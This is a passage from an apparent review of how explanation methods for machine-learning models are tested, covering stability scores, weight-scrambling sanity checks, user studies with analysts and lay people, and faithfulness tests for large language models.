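Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their *local Lipschitz estimate* searches the inputs x′ within a small distance of the patient x for the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the attribution and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. *Max-sensitivity*, which Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, credit to Yeh and colleagues, is the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ on its own. Pereira and colleagues estimate it from 20 random alterations of each input. On both measures, lower means more stable.

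Suppose a risk score is the larger of two numbers, 3x₁ for blood pressure and 4x₂ for glucose, both in rescaled units. Two patients differ slightly in glucose:

| Patient (x₁, x₂) | 3x₁ | 4x₂ | Score | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.74) | 3 | 2.96 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (1, 0.76) | 3 | 3.04 | 3.04 | (0, 4) |

The patients are 0.02 apart, but the gradient changes by √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives a ratio of 250. Both measures rate this explanation as very unstable, yet both gradients are correct. The first patient's score depends only on blood pressure and the second's only on glucose, so a faithful explanation of how the score responds to small changes has to switch abruptly between them. According to the paper that introduced Quantus, stability scores assume that the model's output stays about the same. The output does stay about the same here, so checking it wouldn't warn a tester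 that the model had switched to another feature.

An explanation that gives every patient the same numbers, such as (1, 1), gets a perfect score of 0 on both measures for any model.

Smoothing an explanation also makes it more stable, but it can misrepresent how the model behaves at the exact input. When SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input, its averaged gradient is about (1.60, 1.87) for the first patient and (1.40, 2.13) for the second, a change of only 0.32. These values are correct as averages over the surrounding inputs, but they now rank glucose above blood pressure for the first patient, even though a very small change in her glucose would not affect her score. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast explanations from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input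 changes. The limit is tighter with more noise and looser for models with steeper slopes.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that SHAP and several other methods give similar explanations for similar inputs where the model is smooth. Stability scores therefore depend on the model as well as the method.

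Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff to which a network gave almost the same probability, 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were very different. As with the risk score, both maps could be accurate if the model's slopes change quickly. In their tests on handwritten digits, LIME was the most sensitive to small changes in the input. Some of this sensitivity may come from its random sampling. If two LIME explanations of the same input differ by 0.05, then for two inputs 0.01 apart, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input can be 5 from noise alone, even for a linear model.

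The least stable method can also be the most accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models whose workings are known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging an image classifier may need to see that it reacts to background noise, even if the reaction differs from one picture to the next. They argue that an explanation meant to help someone understand the phenomenon behind the data should focus on what the model uses consistently, and may need to be more stable than the model.

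### Explaining another model that predicts equally well

The two hypothetical models that read glucose from different columns make the same predictions, but faithful explanations of them have to differ. Rawal and colleagues, who made dependence on the model one of AXE's principles, point out that such differences can help people choose which model to deploy. A lender might find that one of two equally accurate models relies on income and the other on postcode, and reject the second because postcode can stand in for race. A score that penalised differences between the explanations would favour methods that hide the reliance on postcode.

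If a method explains two models differently, the difference counts against the method only if the models work in the same way, which a tester usually can't confirm. The tester can at least check whether sampling noise explains the difference by running the method more than once on each model. If explanations of the same model differ as much as explanations of different models, the tester can't learn anything about the models from the comparison.

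Scientists have more reason than lenders to want explanations that agree across retrained models. If correlated genes swap importance ranks from one retrained model to the next, the data is not enough to determine which gene matters, and reporting only one model would hide this. A lender who retrains a model every month owes each applicant the reasons from the model used for her decision, even if they differ from those for last month's model.

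### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the opposite kind of test, in which an explanation should change. A saliency map is an image attribution displayed as a picture. If it describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should alter it. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
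2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Repeat this for each layer below, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by rank correlation or by SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two images.

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's layers to test whether each method's map would change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they scrambled. They compare Guided Backprop to an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph without using any model.

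The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on the measure. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the weights are, so a digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is random.

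In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no general link between images and labels. Its Guided Backprop map changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the images. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so faithful maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. One task joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso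 for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps, so their results don't show how often Guided Backprop succeeds. But a few clear examples are enough to disprove that its maps never depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test gives noisy maps better scores. Two unrelated random maps have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they score well.

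Their other objection is that scrambling from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain dominant after scrambling. A theorem in the paper covers a neuron in a scrambled layer that receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, where the strong ones are at least ten times as large. If the strong signals together raise the neuron's output, the chance that the weak ones raise it by more is at most about 3%.

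Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop did much better than gradients when they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones. But such removal tests can favour compact regions, just as scrambling favours noise. The researchers recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The repaired versions

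Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two repairs, both available in Quantus. *Smooth MPRT* averages each explanation over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. *Efficient MPRT* drops the comparison of maps. It scrambles the whole network and computes

(ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

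where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over many values. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more disordered when the model does.

Averaging away the noise hurt gradient-based methods most, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backprop above them, reversing the original result. However, Efficient MPRT uses a histogram, which ignores where the scores are. If scrambling moved all the importance from the left half of a picture to the right half without changing the values, the explanation would have changed completely, but Efficient MPRT would be zero. In some settings, it also ranked random attributions above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

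Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three versions from 0 to 1, based on how they responded to minor and to disruptive changes in the inputs and the model. One of the repaired versions scored highest in all 16 comparisons, but in one it beat the original by only 0.651 to 0.650, and no version scored above 0.74.

All ten explanation methods they tested changed at least somewhat after scrambling. As a yes-or-no check, the test can therefore still catch a method that ignores the model, but it no longer distinguishes between the common methods. Researchers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after scrambling and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random noise would also have given low similarity. Pereira and colleagues left scrambling out of their benchmark for tabular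 data because they consider it more useful for deep networks.

### Which demands are necessary?

An explanation must be repeatable enough for its intended use. If a clinician reads only the top feature, small changes in the coefficients don't matter, but a top feature that changes with the random seed does. A method can't be faithful if its results stay the same whatever the model does. Its results need not change with every change in the weights, though, since swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves every output the same. Explanations for similar patients need to agree only if the model treats those patients alike, and explanations of equally accurate models need to agree only if the models work alike.

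An explanation can meet several of these demands and still be worthless. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and gives every patient the resulting list of numbers as her attribution. The number next to glucose has nothing to do with how the network uses glucose. But a second run returns the same list, and so does a run on a similar patient, so the VSI is 100% and max-sensitivity is 0. Scrambling the weights produces an unrelated list, so the explanation also passes the original version of the weight-scrambling test.

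## Do explanations help people predict, decide or find errors?

An experiment with people could expose an explanation made of random numbers, because a clinician would learn nothing from it about the network's next output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example for the hospital's network |
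| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without attributions |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers guess the network's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation | A removal test |

Known-answer benchmarks, removal tests and stability scores all belong to the functionally grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the formula, but also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

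Few researchers test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers that contain keywords about explainability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The figure is low partly because the search was broad, and a paper can mention explainability without proposing anything for people to use. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five conference papers that introduced a new method.

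### Predicting what the model will do

In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input.

When people are tested on predicting a model's output, the explanation can easily reveal that output. LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees it during the test can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) avoided this in their forward test by explaining 16 practice examples and testing people on different ones. They also chose cases on which the model was right and wrong equally often, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true label.

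The participants were 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. On the census data, accuracy started at about 71%, and LIME raised it by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. On the film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by one point. No other method clearly helped on either kind of data, although one that shows a similar example improved the counterfactual predictions.

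LIME's success on the census data could be due to chance. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind, and LIME's p-value was 0.014. If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one p-value that low. The students also saw the same practice examples twice, but this repetition alone can't have improved their predictions much, because students who saw several kinds of explanation combined improved by only 0.3 points on the same data.

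An explanation can mislead even a careful reader. The network rated one film review positive, but switched to negative after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original listed five words, including all three that changed, and gave each a weight below 0.04. The constant term in LIME's surrogate model was 0.91. A reader who did the sum correctly would still wrongly expect the review to stay positive, because the surrogate did not capture the effect of the edit.

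Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on images, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which rules out the practice effect. They studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice with further images. There were three tasks:

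- **Huskies and wolves:** a classifier that relies on the background, as in the LIME paper.
- **Leaves:** two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- **Foxes:** kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confuses.

The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's output correctly, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. The control group saw heat maps that highlight eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

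| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradients | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

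The husky result is better evidence than the smaller experiment in the LIME paper. A method's usefulness also depended on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly the best for the huskies. Plain gradients gave no significant improvement there but were among the best for the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed there because they show which regions of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those regions mattered. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, the participant still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour influenced the classifier, and a more faithful map would have the same limitation. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

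*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both kinds of simulation to compare rule-based and weight-based explanations, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation for language models.

### Making decisions with a model's help

Few jobs require anyone to guess a model's output, a task called forward simulation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation didn't predict how much explanations helped with a real task. Experiments therefore need to test decisions directly and compare people who see explanations with people who see only the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues found that five anaesthesiologists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen when they had a model's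 predictions with SHAP explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that nobody in that study saw the predictions alone, so the predictions might have produced the improvement without SHAP.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared how three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases when given different information. A deployed model was uncertain about these purchases, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's risk score, and finally the score with the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models.

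Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases, but made it more like the analysts' normal work by using the actual fraud rate of 15% and letting them pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its value. Blocking an honest one counted as 0.8 times its value, because the customer might pay another way or never come back.

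| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus | Seconds, Jesus | Accuracy, Amarasinghe | Seconds, Amarasinghe | Revenue lost, Amarasinghe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
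| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the original experiment, showing the score reduced the analysts' accuracy to about that of a coin toss, and explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues call that recovery statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. In the repeat experiment, the score raised accuracy and saved time. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and showing random features worked about as well as showing real attributions.

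Analysts with LIME had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue, so the choice of measure matters. They caught 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% when they saw only the score, and a missed fraud is expensive. These differences may be due to chance. Even so, accuracy is a poor measure here, since someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time.

The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they referred about as many cases to senior colleagues either way. Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a weak substitute for measuring whether it did.

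Both fraud experiments had only three participants, so they are weak evidence about analysts in general. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order. In the repeat, TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw and the sham ones were the last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Several parts of the design changed at once, so we can't tell which of them altered the result.

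### Finding the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for almost any given apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

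People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients were worst. On typical apartments, seeing the two-feature model's coefficients didn't make people follow its predictions more closely, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this price less than participants who couldn't. For a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

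Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also corrected the model better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price themselves before seeing the model. A hospital could likewise ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the network's output and its explanation.

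Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images with the same label. The test set deliberately included images the classifier labelled correctly, ordinary images it mislabelled, and images altered to fool it.

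| What people saw besides the confidence | Correct decisions, everyday objects and animals | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that doesn't use the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that raises the classifier's confidence most. For everyday images, neither it nor Grad-CAM was significantly better than a heat map that marks the most prominent object. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse. Few lay people can tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog, and Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations of the altered dog images tended to make users agree with the wrong label. Among eleven machine-learning researchers, the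 group shown similar images also did better (77%) than the group shown Grad-CAM (68%), but each group had only five or six people.

People who build models can misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) interviewed practitioners about common problems in building models, then observed 11 data scientists looking for such problems with SHAP or with InterpretML's readable models, and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. This happened even with InterpretML, whose explanations come straight from the model, so making an explanation exact doesn't ensure that a trained user will question what it shows.

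### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

If an automatic score predicted which explanations help people, researchers could use it instead of these slow and expensive experiments. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test and found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship. The methods that helped least with the huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores.

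Six methods per task are too few to establish that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. The deletion test is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so the relationship could appear weak even if usefulness depends strongly on faithfulness.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave people and a network the same masked photographs of angry and happy faces. Each photograph showed only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, from 5% to 60% of the image. The 62 participants recognised the emotion best with Guided Backprop and worst with plain gradients. The network's accuracy on the masked images gave no clear ranking of the methods.

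Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what matters to people. But their participants had to recognise an emotion, not predict or judge the network. Guided Backprop behaves much like an edge detector, and the outline of a smile is easy to recognise whether or not the network uses it. A method that always showed the eyes and mouth, regardless of the network, might have beaten all three methods.

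Nguyen and colleagues tested a different kind of score, which measures how well a heat map overlaps with a box people drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlation between three such scores and users' correct decisions was between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07. The result is a reason not to use overlap with hand-drawn boxes as a stand-in for usefulness. It isn't evidence about faithfulness, because these scores measure plausibility.

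*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) also measures plausibility, because it checks an automatic score against lists of emotive words and image regions that people have marked.

### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Experiments with people measure usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for the usual mix of unaltered everyday photographs. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 81% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 85%, and people who also saw a heat map reached 87% to 89%, even when the map came from the program that doesn't use the classifier. Those maps contained no information about how the classifier worked, but people who saw them tended to reject more labels, which helped them catch its mistakes.

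The apartment experiments show the reverse. The explanation was completely faithful because it showed people the coefficients that made up the model, but seeing them made people worse at correcting the model's biggest mistake.

A poor result can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that people misunderstood a correct one. *Rules or Weights?* helps separate these causes by comparing a participant's guess with the surrogate's output as well as the model's. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the hospital's network for 70 patients out of 100. A clinician who reproduces the surrogate's output every time has understood the explanation, but predicts the network correctly for only 70 patients. If she matches the surrogate for only 60, part of the problem is that she misreads it.

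Without such a comparison, the user can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* gives the example of a heat map for a photograph of a bird. If the map highlights an unexpected region, the model may be using the wrong evidence, or the explanation may be misrepresenting a good model.

One reply is that explanations exist to be useful. Jesus and colleagues argue that fidelity, stability and ease of reading are weak evidence that an explanation helps the people who make decisions with it. Rawal and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from earlier user studies that explanations must mainly help people predict what the model will do. This reply seems right for the online shop. If attributions slow the analysts down and save no money, the shop has no reason to display them just because they are faithful.

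But the reply doesn't apply to everyone who needs an explanation. An applicant who was refused credit isn't performing a task that a researcher could measure, and an unfaithful list of reasons doesn't give her the explanation she needs, no matter how much it improves loan officers' decisions.

An explanation can also stop being useful when circumstances change. The heat maps that ignored the classifier helped because people rejected more labels, and enough of those labels were wrong. With a more accurate classifier, the same maps could lead people to reject more correct labels, and people couldn't tell from the maps that the classifier had changed.

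## Do the methods and the tests carry over to large language models?

The hospital's network returns one risk score per patient, so it is clear which number an explanation is about. A large language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and repeats. Attribution methods can treat the prompt's tokens as features, but the user then has to make several choices that are mostly settled in advance when the data is a table of patients.

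### Which output, and which features?

Suppose a clinician pastes a patient's notes into a language model, which answers "Probably diabetes". An attribution could explain the probability of the word "diabetes", given the word before it, or the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the two words' probabilities. Say these are 0.5 for "Probably" and 0.8 for "diabetes", and that deleting the word "unconfirmed" from the notes lowers the 0.5 to 0.25 but doesn't change the 0.8. The probability of the whole answer then halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, so "unconfirmed" looks important to the whole answer even though it has no effect on the probability of "diabetes".

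Another problem is that a model can word the same answer in different ways. Deleting a polite phrase from the prompt might make "Probably diabetes" less likely and "Diabetes, most likely" more likely. An attribution computed for "Probably diabetes" would credit the phrase, even though the diagnosis hasn't changed. Researchers often avoid both problems by using the language model as a classifier. They ask it for a single label, such as "positive" or "negative", and explain the probability of that label.

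Tokens are awkward features because the tokenizer may split a word into several of them. Suppose a word raises the score by 0.3, but only when all three of its tokens are present. Each token gets a Shapley value of 0.1 and can rank below a less important word that is a single token worth 0.2. Adding up the three values restores the 0.3. With occlusion, each token gets 0.3, because deleting any one of them removes the word's whole effect, and the three values add up to 0.9.

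*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) suggests that splitting words into many tokens dilutes the attribution scores in languages that a model's tokens fit badly. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, needs about eight times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, and only 1.8 times as many for French. But its attributions did much better on the paper's faithfulness test in Hindi than in French, so other factors must matter too.

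Using larger units can change the result. In a small experiment with 50 school maths problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a model's answer depended on parts of its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 when the parts were tokens and 0.80 when they were whole reasoning steps.

Grouping also saves computation. Exact Shapley values for a prompt of 200 tokens would require about 10⁶⁰ runs of the model. Grouping the tokens into ten sentences reduces this to 1,024 runs, but the result can't show which word in a sentence mattered. KernelSHAP's default sampling would use 2,448 runs for the 200 tokens, or about 20 minutes at half a second each. Gradients take far less computation but require access to the model's weights, which companies with closed models don't provide. Integrated Gradients also needs a lot of memory, and Basu and Chakraborty left it out for models with seven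 billion or more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Deleting words can change the meaning of a sentence or break it. Deleting "no" from the note "no history of diabetes" turns it into a fluent statement that the patient has had the disease. Deleting "history" instead leaves "no of diabetes", which is unlike the text the model was trained on. The model's score may change in the first case because the meaning changed, and in the second because the input is unusual.

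### Libraries for text

Inseq, a library for models that generate text, has no built-in scores for testing its attributions, according to *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). Captum, which had a new release in April 2026, offers 22 attribution methods but only two scores, infidelity and sensitivity. The ferret library has five attribution methods and six scores, and includes texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label. Dhaini and colleagues consider some of ferret's faithfulness scores inaccurate because the scores are computed by deleting whole tokens.

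Their own library, EvalxNLP, combines eight attribution methods with nine scores. Two of its faithfulness scores randomly blank part of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, instead of deleting the whole token. How much they blank depends on the token's attribution. In a trial on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, SHAP matched people's markings best, and Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations. Twenty people rated the library as easy to use, but their ratings are little evidence of whether its explanations are right.

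EvalxNLP handles only classification, and some other research on "large language models" has the same limit. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six explanation methods on models such as BERT, which read text but don't write answers. LIME did best overall, and on one model it scored 0.97 out of 1 for agreement with people. That score measures plausibility and comes from classifying film reviews and tweets by sentiment.

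### Comparing an explanation with random words

Removing most of a text usually damages a model's output whichever words remain. Basu and Chakraborty's test, ICE (short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation), therefore compares an explanation with random selections of the same number of tokens from the same text. It is a version of the sufficiency test. It keeps the highest-ranked tokens, removes or replaces the others, and computes

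retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text gets 0.50. An attribution ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest, and these two words alone get 0.72. The retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. If this beats 46 of 50 random selections, the explanation has a *win rate* of 92%.

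When the test fills the gaps with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the model's input is "gorgeous a seductive an". Its score is 0.61, retention falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%. On Basu and Chakraborty's scale, a win rate above 60% counts as faithful, 50% to 55% as near random, and below 50% as "anti-faithful".

Scores for very short texts are slightly too low, because the formula counts a tie as a loss. Five words contain only ten different pairs, so a random pair matches the explanation's pair one time in ten. Even the best pair would beat a random pair only about 90% of the time on average, and a randomly chosen explanation would do so about 45% of the time. In longer texts, exact matches are too rare to matter.

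The main experiment covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Llama. The four English tasks were judging short and long film reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attributions came from gradients or from *attention*, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Each test kept the top 20% of tokens. Basu and Chakraborty tried LIME only on BERT and didn't test SHAP, so the win rates below are not evidence about either.

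| Model and task | Win rate for attention, other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, same task | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, long reviews | 44.0% | 38.3% |

For Llama 3.2, which attribution method looks better depends on whether the test uses deletion or replacement. On the sentence task, attention and gradients had similar win rates after deletion (86.4% and 83.7%). After replacement, the rate for gradients barely changed, at 83.4%, while the rate for attention fell below 50%.

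That gap of 44 points is the largest in the experiment. For attention, the two versions of the test differed by less than ten points in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In five combinations, switching versions moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both versions and treating agreement as strong evidence. Agreement rules out an effect peculiar to deletion, but both versions run the model on scrambled text. Their examples of "genuinely faithful" explanations are just cases in which both win rates were high, so these examples can't confirm that high win rates mean faithfulness.

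With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18. In some short reviews, they ranked the word "a" above every adjective and lost to all 50 random selections. But half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals for other win rates extend up to about five points either way, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random. GPT-2's gradients failed much more clearly on the sentence task, with a win rate of 29.5%.

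The wording of the prompt can matter even more. GPT-2's gradients had win rates of 15%, 24% and 69% with three prompts for the sentence task. GPT-2 chose the right answer only 31% to 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three answers. An explanation of a guess can still be faithful, but it may not reveal much about how a competent model does the task.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether win rates on the sentence task correlated with the overlap between the top tokens and the words people had marked as reasons. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, every correlation was within 0.033 of zero. A weak link remains possible, because the samples of roughly 350 to 500 texts were only large enough to detect correlations of about 0.14 or more, and noise in the win rates could also hide a link. Still, the result does not support using agreement with human markings as a substitute for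 a faithfulness test.

The random comparison is the part of ICE most worth copying. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to the written reasoning of ten larger models by deleting reasoning steps and asking for a new answer. This method also works with closed models. In one case, deleting the chosen steps gave a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but the win rate against deleting random steps was only 19%. The plain score and the win rate led to different verdicts in 44% of 120 combinations, though that figure depends on their decision to count any plain score above 0.5 as a pass.

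The comparison makes the test take about 50 times as much computation. One model and task took around 15 minutes on a single graphics card, which is manageable for models of this size. Basu and Chakraborty haven't shown that the comparison is practical for token-level tests of models with 70 billion parameters or more. Their token-level results also concern labels, so those results don't show how to test an attribution for a paragraph that a model wrote.

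### When a language model puts the scores into words

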